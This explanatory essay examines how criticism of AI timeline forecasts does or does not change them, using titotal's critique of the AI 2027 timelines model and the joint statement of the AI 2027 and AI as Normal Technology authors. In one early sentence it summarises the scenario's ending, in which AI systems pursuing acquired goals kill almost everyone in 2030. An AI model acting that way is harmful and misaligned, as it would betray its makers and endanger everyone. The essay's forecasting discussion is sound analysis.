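# How to Structure Critique of AI Risk Forecasts So That It Changes Conclusions

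## What counts as success when a forecast is criticised

AI forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability and what will happen when it does. Researchers, forecasting groups and AI companies publish them, and some people plan careers and policies around them. The best-known forecasts attract detailed criticism, but often neither the forecaster nor the critic changes their mind. Scientists and intelligence agencies have had similar trouble and have developed formal procedures for handling their disputes. Whether those procedures could help with AI forecasts depends on what a critique is meant to achieve, which depends on the kind of forecast being criticised.

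### Three kinds of forecast

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) within about a year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and ends up with AI that shares its makers' goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the small group that produced the scenario.

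Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, explained the team's approach in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team tried to get the large points right, such as the timing and the extent of government involvement, and then filled in details that it considered individually unlikely. Lifland gave the particular goals that the AI acquires in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. So a critic who shows that one such detail is improbable is telling the team something it already believed. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved this problem. If an upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer using that method will always leave it out, although the chance of at least one upheaval in two years is about 52%.

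Alongside the scenario, the team published a quantitative model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions starts from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters extend the upward trend in time horizons until the horizon is long enough for an AI to count as a superhuman coder, allowing for AI speeding up AI research along the way. Nobody knows the right values for the inputs, so they run the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges, and the forecast is the resulting range of dates.

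A stated probability of catastrophe contains only a number, a bad outcome and usually a deadline. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, put it at 0.38%. A critic of either number can examine only the reasons people give for it, because there is no plot or code to check.

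### Mode, median and all-things-considered forecast

A forecaster who names a year may mean the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. The two differ when the possible dates stretch further in one direction than the other. This is true of forecasts for AI milestones, because a future milestone cannot arrive before today but might arrive very late.

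Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen that year. The median falls in 2030, because the cumulative probability is 47% at the end of 2029 and 57% a year later.

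The 2027 in the scenario's title was a mode, meaning the single most likely year. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives both medians, and the team wrote it because journalists had confused these figures.

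An all-things-considered forecast is what the forecaster believes will happen in the world, after adjusting a model's output for whatever the model leaves out. In April 2025, the two versions of the timelines model had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because Lifland gave some weight to other ways of estimating the date and to the possibility that the model was flawed or missing something. An adjustment can also change the range without changing the median, so tracking only the median can miss it. When the team released a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo kept its median date but widened the range on both sides, ending with a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

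Confusing these quantities can make it look as if a forecaster has changed their mind when they haven't, or exaggerate a real change. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the AI Futures Project, papers including the *Guardian* and the *Independent* had compared the old mode with a date from the new model, and had mistaken the model's default settings, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's view. With Lifland's settings the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031, which looks like a delay of nearly five years from 2027. Kokotajlo had in fact moved his median for AGI later, but by a smaller amount, from 2028 to December 2030.

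The question a forecast answers can also change while its number stays the same. Until August 2026, the team had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments deliberately slowing AI down. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A critic who expects heavy regulation could therefore give a much later date without disagreeing about the technology.

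### Five outcomes of a critique

With those terms in hand, there are five results that a critic might reasonably call success:

1. The forecaster corrects an error, such as a bug in the code, a wrong input or a misleading sentence.
2. The model's output moves.
3. The author's all-things-considered forecast moves.
4. The gap between the disputing camps narrows. This is convergence, and it concerns only the distance between the probabilities or dates that the parties state.
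5. Accuracy improves, meaning that the forecasts end up nearer to what happens.

Any of these can easily happen with little effect on the next, as an invented example shows. A forecaster publishes a model whose median for some milestone is the start of 2028. The forecaster does not trust the model much, so gives it one tenth of the weight and gives nine tenths to other evidence, which points to the start of 2033. The resulting personal median is mid-2032. A critic, whose own median is 2045, finds a serious bug. Fixing it moves the model's median five years, to the start of 2033, but moves the forecaster's personal median only six months.

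Now suppose that the two of them keep talking and, with no new evidence, agree to meet halfway.

| | Before the critique | After the bug fix | After the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's median | 2028 | 2033 | 2033 |
| Forecaster's own median | mid-2032 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Critic's median | 2045 | 2045 | 2039 |
| Gap between the two people | 12.5 years | 12 years | none |
| Their average error if the milestone arrives in 2029 | 9.75 years | 10 years | 10 years |
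| Their average error if it arrives in 2037 | 6.25 years | 6 years | 2 years |

If the milestone arrives in 2029, fixing the bug made the forecaster's estimate slightly less accurate and the model's much less accurate, even though the bug was real. The compromise closed the twelve-year gap between the forecaster and the critic but did not reduce their average error, because the critic moved six years closer to the correct date and the forecaster moved six years further away. In general, two people who meet in the middle reduce their average error only if the truth lay between their original estimates.

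Something similar may have happened with the 2025 timelines model, in which critics found real mistakes. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing them moved one version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. Lifland's AGI median also moved, from 2031 to 2033, partly for that reason. But in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher likely to arrive in 2027. (That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.) If they are right, the 2025 repairs were sound but made the forecasts less accurate, because the mistakes the critics caught had been offsetting errors in the other direction.

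Bugs in a model are still worth fixing. A model that gives the right date because two mistakes cancel out will go wrong as soon as one of them changes, and until then nobody can learn much from it. But when someone changes their forecast, that shows only that the critique persuaded them. The goal is accuracy. Convergence is good evidence of accuracy mainly when it follows from a test that both sides accepted as fair before they saw the answer, because people also converge when they are tired, polite or talking to someone more senior.

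### Why long-range forecasts are hard to argue about

Waiting to see what happens hardly helps to settle disputes about the largest questions. In the extinction estimates above, the experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving to 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. The ratio between these probabilities is about 1.03, so survival would barely favour the superforecasters. Extinction would be far more informative, but nobody would be alive to learn from it.

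Nearer events do give some feedback. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found most of them too slow, with superforecasters among the furthest behind. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems that its AI had found. This record should lower confidence in slow forecasts of AI capability. It has much less bearing on whether capable AI would kill people, which is the subject of much of the disagreement about catastrophe.

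Even interim results need some interpretation. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% or 84%, depending on whether they used the mean or the median. They explained why they thought 65% was the better guide, but readers could still choose the figure that best supported their own view of the scenario.

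Other inputs rest on judgment. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its new model's parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Some of those guesses greatly affect the forecast, including whether the time horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate or each doubling will come faster than the last. Switching from accelerating to steady doublings, with Kokotajlo's other settings held fixed, delayed the Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, by five years, to 2034. Past measurements fit either curve tolerably well. If a critic says the guess is bad and the forecaster says it is the best available, neither can cite a fact that would require the other to concede.

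Reputation also makes it harder for people to change their conclusions, though the evidence for this is more anecdotal. A forecaster with a year in the title of a famous work cannot revise it quietly, and the newspaper stories of January 2026 show how a routine revision can look like a retreat. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario probably contained too few wild events, but that each one added would give critics something to attack. Critics also have positions to protect, particularly after calling someone's work bad in public. The AI Futures Project has tried to make revision easier by paying people who find mistakes and by publishing regular updates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, after moving them later the year before. This shows that well-known forecasters can revise publicly in either direction,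 and it probably helps if they have said beforehand that they will.

### Three formal mechanisms

Most criticism of AI forecasts appears in essays or threads after the forecaster has published a conclusion, when changing it is hardest. Three procedures from other fields introduce criticism earlier or give it a formal role.

An adversarial collaboration is joint research by people who disagree. Before collecting data, they agree on a test and on what each side expects it to show. A neutral arbiter usually helps by settling arguments about the design, and often runs the study. This early agreement is the main intervention, although both sides stay involved through the analysis.

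In a red-team review, a group from outside the team that produced an analysis or plan challenges it. The group may work alongside the analysts or start once they have a draft conclusion, but preferably while the organisation can still act on the findings.

A registered report is a journal article that reviewers assess and the journal accepts based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the results. The journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds, provided the researchers follow the agreed plan. Reviewers criticise the study before the data come in, when they can still improve it and neither side knows which result it will have to defend.

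Two of these procedures need data that will arrive soon enough for the participants to care, and a forecast about 2035 or 2100 does not supply any. The disputants first have to find a crux that somebody can answer within months, meaning a question whose answer would change a party's view on the larger matter. How much AI speeds up programmers today might be such a question for the date of full coding automation, but it is much less clear what would serve for the chance of extinction by 2100.

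## The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

The critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model was detailed enough to show how much a careful outsider can change. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal posted a long examination of the model's reasoning and code. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and published a point-by-point answer in December. The team also kept dated records of its forecasts, so readers can trace which ones changed and, less precisely, why.

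### How the model reached its dates

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, estimates how many times AI's time horizon has to double and how long each doubling will take. It starts from 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the usual 50%. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years of working time, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. They set the next doubling at 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7-month average since 2019 and the faster pace since 2024.

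Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether later doublings would take the same time, so they split their probability among three possibilities. Lifland gave 45% to steady doubling, which is exponential growth, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that slow down. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

The superexponential curve has the odd property of reaching infinity in a finite time. The first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

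| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Months, steady doubling | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 256 hours (about a month and a half of work) | 45 | 29 |
| 16 | about 8 work-years | 72 | 37 |
| 20 | about 130 work-years | 90 | 40 |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | 45 |

Jurkovic's requirement for a superhuman coder is met at about the tenth doubling, and Lifland's just after the sixteenth. That difference moves the forecast by more than two years with steady doubling, but by about eight months on the superexponential curve. Anyone who accepts the curve therefore gets a date before 2029, almost regardless of how capable they think a superhuman coder has to be.

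The model then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. It then shortened the total time to account for AI helping with AI research. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027.

The more elaborate version, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. It then adds time for everything that RE-Bench leaves out. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, about 3 for juggling projects and learning a company's own methods, 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything forgotten. These total about three and a half years at the 2024 rate of progress, before counting any speedup from AI. This version's median was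 December 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch, a forecasting company that supplied its own inputs. Lifland trusted it more than the simpler version, although most of the later argument was about the simpler one.

### The superexponential curve

titotal's main objection was that Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason to choose this curve. One of their arguments even pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies used to hold finished models back for longer, reportedly seven months for GPT-4 and only about one for a recent rival, and took this as a sign of acceleration. But if the delay has been shrinking, release dates make progress look faster than it was. The team accepted this and has since marked the argument as mistaken.

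titotal also pointed out that the date at which the curve reaches infinity does not depend on where it starts. The calculation above uses the length of the first doubling and the 10% figure, and the 15 minutes appears nowhere in it. titotal described a Reddit user's experiment in which the starting horizon was 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's single most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

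In its December reply, the AI Futures Project said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI is, not on the date. This removes the absurdity. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each took 10% less time than the one before, and the doubling after those 36 took 4.5 months, the first would have taken about 16 years. But the reply also shows that METR's measured horizon has little effect on this half of the forecast, which depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and on a guess that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

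The team made a better case for the general shape of the curve than it had in April. Time horizons are measured in human working time, so an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The team also argued that later doublings should be easier because they depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and the ability to notice mistakes. Planning carries over from one task to another more easily than specialised knowledge does.

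The argument from infinity is sound, but it doesn't establish when the speeding-up begins. As the team acknowledged, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, far above 15 minutes. Lifland also estimated how much easier each doubling gets, without first checking how the estimates would affect the forecast. The estimates implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% less between weeks and years. The team found no comparably simple formula that fitted these intuitions better, so it kept the old one and lowered the central estimate of the reduction per doubling from 10% to 8%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that change alone moves the point at which the time horizon becomes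 infinite from 45 months to 56.

The team agreed that its original reasoning had been underdeveloped. But after more thought, it concluded that it should have given the superexponential curve more than 45%, which moved it further from titotal's position on the point titotal cared about most.

titotal had more support for a narrower complaint, that the model treated the 10% as a known constant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, defended most of the model but agreed that nearly all its inputs should be uncertain. Lifland had in fact started varying the figure in a May update, and doing so moved the median by one month. The complaint was correct, but it made little difference to the headline date.

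### A bug that showed up when the model ran backwards

titotal's most productive test was a backcast, which means running a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. The part that failed was the allowance for AI speeding up AI research. Run back to 2022, the model implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than it had been then. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by somewhere between 3% and 30%. The speedup factor for 2022 was itself well below 1, as if AI had been slowing researchers down at a time when they hardly used it.

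The cause was a mistake in the formula for interpolating the speedup factor between its 2025 value, about 1.1, and its value when a superhuman coder arrives, for which Lifland's median was 8.5. The code interpolated geometrically between those two numbers, so halfway there the factor was √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate geometrically only the part above 1, which is AI's contribution, and that would have given 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. In the model, software accounted for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half, so at the halfway point overall AI progress was about twice its 2024 pace when it should have been 1.4 times.

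titotal did not diagnose this as a slip. The critique presented the formula as a bad modelling choice. Someone in the discussion that followed suggested that human-driven progress should stay constant while only the AI-driven part grew. That is the formula Lifland had meant to write. Fixing it moved the median nine months later. Lifland accepted responsibility, and the team said it would have found the bug if it had run a backcast before publishing.

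The fix also weakened another of titotal's objections, that the superexponential curve in the original code matched METR's past measurements poorly. In the corrected code, that curve matched them much better, and the steady-doubling curve matched the earliest ones worse. The team attributed the better fit largely to luck, since nobody had designed for it. That is a fair assessment, and a reason not to give backcasts too much weight for or against a curve.

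### The write-up and the graph

titotal also charged that the write-up misrepresented the code. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when the first step of the benchmarks-and-gaps version would occur, and the fit pointed to 2026. But the simulation did not use the fit. It used ranges they had entered by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first called this a falsehood, believing the write-up had left the ranges out, but withdrew the word after finding them in one of its tables.

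The team replied that the fit had informed the ranges, and that the two forecasters' ranges could hardly have differed if both had come straight from one fit. It conceded that the text was unclear and added a sentence. It also qualified its claim that changing the assumed ceiling on RE-Bench scores made little difference. The claim held for the ceilings the team had tried, but titotal had noticed that AI would never match the best humans, which required a score of 1.5, if the ceiling was below that score. "Misrepresents" was too strong a word for any of this, but a reader could easily have thought that the data had determined a date that was really a judgment.

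The complaint about the graph was more serious. The *AI 2027* website showed a curve rising through METR's measurements towards a superhuman coder in March 2027, and members of the team shared versions of it on social media and a blog. The curve was a sketch that neither version of the model had produced. It assumed that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, nonetheless cited new OpenAI models that landed on the curve as support for the team's predictions.

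The team apologised for this. Lifland had planned to replace the sketch with a real trajectory from the model but ran out of time. While preparing the reply, the team also found that an error in its code had made the sketch climb too fast in 2025. It argued that the mistake had weakened its own case, because the model's central trajectory was lower than the sketch in 2025 and strong results from new AI models would have looked even more impressive beside it. The team is right about the direction of the evidence, but this doesn't help a reader who took the close match between the curve and the past measurements as a sign that the model had passed a test.

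titotal's last major point was that the data could not choose between very different futures. METR had 11 measurements. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A further exercise with six curves gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

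The team agreed with all of this and said that the section would have fit on its own blog. The two sides disagreed about how to respond, which no further checking of the code could have resolved. In titotal's view, the spread was a reason not to publish yearly forecasts, because they would only make people overconfident. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it was a reason to use judgment, since the data would not settle the matter and people had to plan for something.

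### How far the forecasts moved

The corrections moved the simpler version's median, with Lifland's inputs, by 27 months in total. The larger share of that shift came from a series of changes Lifland made in May 2025, before titotal had published anything. Peter Johnson, another outside reader, had suggested or inspired those changes, though titotal usually gets the credit.

| Version of the model | Median for a superhuman coder | Source of the change |
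|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | |
| May 2025 update | February 2029 | Peter Johnson |
| May update with the bug fixed | November 2029 | titotal |

A better treatment of diminishing returns in AI research accounted for 13 of Johnson's 18 months. Johnson also received $500. In thezvi's account, the May update was a response to a draft of titotal's critique, but Lifland and Jurkovic credit Johnson with all of it. Together the two sets of corrections cut the model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

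The forecasters' own views are harder to trace. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that titotal's points would not significantly move their overall median. Lifland later struck out that statement and added that the resulting changes might plausibly move it significantly. The AI Futures Project has since published a history of both men's median dates for AGI, reconstructing some older ones from partial records.

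| When | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed the move from 2031 to 2033 to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". "Downlift" appears to refer to METR's trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Lifland did not say how much of the two-year shift came from each. The corrections came partly from Johnson. The next move, to 2035, followed early results from the team's replacement model.

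None of the explanations recorded for Kokotajlo's dates mentions titotal. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that colleagues Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. In a comment under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the team said it was by then too late to move the whole story back a year. In August, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2029 after discussing timelines with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and in November said that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario.

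The changes in 2025 were small compared with the full history. Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. Lifland remembers several reasons, including surprising benchmark results, early versions of the model, and time spent around people who expected AGI sooner. Whether or not the last is a good reason to change a forecast, it probably had as much effect as many published critiques.

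That replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model. The AI Futures Project said much of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. The bug that titotal's backcast had exposed was in this part of the model.

Some of the new design looks like a response to titotal. The simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can compare it with the past, and the team used backcasts of research speedups to choose its inputs. The team also dropped RE-Bench, which titotal had called pointless. It says titotal's feedback influenced its later modelling in less direct ways than the bug fix. But Johnson had already shown that the old model handled diminishing returns badly, and the new one treats them more fully. The team was also planning to model automation in more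 detail, and might have lowered its estimates without outside prompting.

Only nine months of the delay can therefore be confidently attributed to titotal's critique. The true effect was probably larger, because an error in the estimated research speedup would have made the team look harder at that whole part of the model, but it was probably well short of three to five years. A tighter estimate would need a record from before the critique of what the team already planned to change.

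The delay also doesn't show that titotal was right about when superhuman coders will arrive, since titotal gave no date and the team moved its forecasts earlier again in 2026.

### The word "bad" and the case for a flawed model

titotal put the word "bad" in the title of the critique and repeated the judgment in its introduction. Lifland had already checked a draft for factual errors, and titotal praised the team's openness, so the exchange itself was more cordial than the headline. In his post, thezvi called the substance excellent and objected to the packaging, which he thought served mainly to lower the scenario's standing with people who read no further. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the title. Private discussion with the team had already happened, Nanda argued, and the public post was there to tell everyone else that a prestigious piece of work did not deserve its prestige.

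Nanda and thezvi were judging the title against different goals. The word did nothing to improve the model, though it doesn't seem to have done much harm either, since the team still paid the bounty and fixed the bug. A blunt title may well have helped change what readers believed, but nobody measured their beliefs before and after.

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a different lesson, that work on AI risk should go through formal modelling and traditional peer review. In thezvi's view, peer review had just happened, in public and at higher quality than a journal would have managed. Both views have some support. Titotal, a stranger with access to the code, found a real error, but had meant to ignore *AI 2027* until a video about it reached millions of views, and then did the checking in spare time. Casual inspection was not a substitute for that checking. In *The practical value of flawed models*,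 another reader who had experimented with the code reported setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, yet missing many of the problems titotal found. If a reviewer had asked for a backcast before publication, some of this later work would have been unnecessary.

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended publishing the model anyway by arguing that people cannot avoid acting on some view of when AGI will arrive. Lifland gave the example of law school, which costs a lot up front and pays off over decades. Someone who refuses to estimate when AGI will arrive but enrols has still assumed that it is probably not imminent. Lifland thought a model with known faults, adjusted by judgment, was a better basis for such choices than judgment alone. Publishing it also let people like titotal and Johnson find the faults. The team added that large errors are normal in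 this field. It said that correcting a few inputs in an earlier, well-regarded model by the researcher Tom Davidson would move the median from around 2040 to around 2030.

That last example also counts against the model, since a method whose answer can move ten years after a correction is a weak guide to whether to go to law school. Some readers made a stronger objection, that a formal model can be worse than none because its precision persuades people. One cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that governments' supporters had used to justify austerity before critics found a spreadsheet error in it. The team insisted that it had never presented its forecast as rigorous in the way physics is, but it had published the model without a prominent warning about how much of it rested on intuition. Lifland worried in June that a warning might lead readers to dismiss the work altogether.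 The team added one in December, though it could have done so in April with very little effort.

titotal's own advice was to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed, but thought the advice hard to follow without numbers. Somebody who considers AGI equally likely in each of the next thousand years is extremely uncertain, and so is somebody who gives modest weight to AI company executives who expect it within a few years, yet the two should plan very differently. Lifland noted that titotal had never said how likely AGI was by, for instance, 2030. titotal did write a scenario of a future with mediocre AI for a contest the team ran, but said that it was not a forecast. With only one side's probabilities on record, nobody can say whether the exchange brought the two any closer together.

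## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University went further than titotal by publishing a rival account of AI's future. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), happened to come out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and many readers saw the two as opposite ends of a spectrum. The two teams argued for months on podcasts and in writing. In November 2025 they published a joint essay on what they agreed about, and enough has happened since to assess some of its predictions.

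### Two accounts of what AI will do

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the scenario with them, think AI companies will more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. They expect progress to speed up sharply once AI research is automated, because better AI would then build still better AI, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. In their account, a technology changes society in four stages: researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, early users learn to use those products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage takes decades. Narayanan gave the example of factories in a keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Factory owners first tried swapping their steam engines for electric generators,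 which did not work. The gains came only after they had rebuilt their factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect a laboratory breakthrough to transform the economy soon afterwards, though they do expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did.

### The debates and the written replies

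Before either work existed, Kokotajlo and Narayanan had looked for common ground in Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). After publication, Lifland was to debate Kapoor online on 6 May 2025, according to MacKenzie's *Live Debate*, an announcement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Kokotajlo debated Narayanan a month later in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), and debated Kapoor separately. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they liked moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten within a year. Participants could ask basic questions without embarrassment because the recording would be edited before publication.

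Kokotajlo conceded at least one point in conversation. In 2021, he had written an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor thought its technical predictions were eerily accurate but its social predictions were mostly wrong in direction. Kokotajlo accepted the criticism of his social predictions on a podcast, though events had largely settled the question by then.

Scott Alexander wrote the *AI 2027* team's main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that courts and hospitals still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to predict reoffending or illness. Alexander answered that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Moreover, in the *AI 2027* scenario, only AI companies, governments and armed forces need to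 adopt AI quickly. The companies face few obstacles to using their own models, and a superintelligence could help remove obstacles elsewhere.

The two sides disagreed about how fast AI was spreading at the time. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The questions differed, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap, and neither side reconciled the figures in these replies. This part of the dispute was about the present, so a better survey could have settled much of it.

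### Why they could not meet in the middle

Alexander called recursive self-improvement the "key point of disagreement" and complained that Narayanan and Kapoor had treated it as a side issue. If self-improvement begins within two to ten years, as the *AI 2027* team expects, it would produce AI so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was not a crux for them, because even an AI that could redesign itself would run into external limits. Clinical trials, for example, may need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however clever the drug's designer. But they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened, so it looks at least partly like a crux.

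More generally, they thought the two sides failed to converge because each has a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another. Someone who mixes pieces of both may end up with an inconsistent position. For instance, a date halfway between the two camps' dates might not follow from either account of how AI affects society. Narayanan and Kapoor said that if they were wrong, their whole view would probably be wrong.

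When the *AI 2027* team pressed for a description of the world of 2035 or 2045, the *AI as Normal Technology* team declined, arguing that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already think the technology will determine the outcome. They also gave Alexander no date or probability. He had to guess that they meant something like 50 to 100 years, based on their analogy with the gap between industrialisation and electrification.

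They are right that averaging two theories can produce nonsense. But a person can find both theories coherent and still think one is 80% likely to be right and the other 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such numbers because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating them. That worry is reasonable, but without numbers, as with titotal, any change of mind is hard to detect.

One exchange came close to a testable dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there was no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never thought biology set the limit, since human ability depends mostly on learning and tools. The two sides argued about what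 "human ability" meant, when they could have agreed on a set of questions and a team of forecasters and waited for the results.

### What both sides signed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points of agreement. The essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants including Larsen, Kapoor and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

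Several depend on "strong AGI", by which they meant AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, at virtually everything, and do it faster and cheaper. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until then, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They also made predictions with rough dates:

- AI will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. By 2027 or 2028 it is "possible" that a single system will do so on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests too.
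- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Even by 2029, AI may be unusable in high-assurance settings, where a rare failure could be unacceptable.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year humans will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

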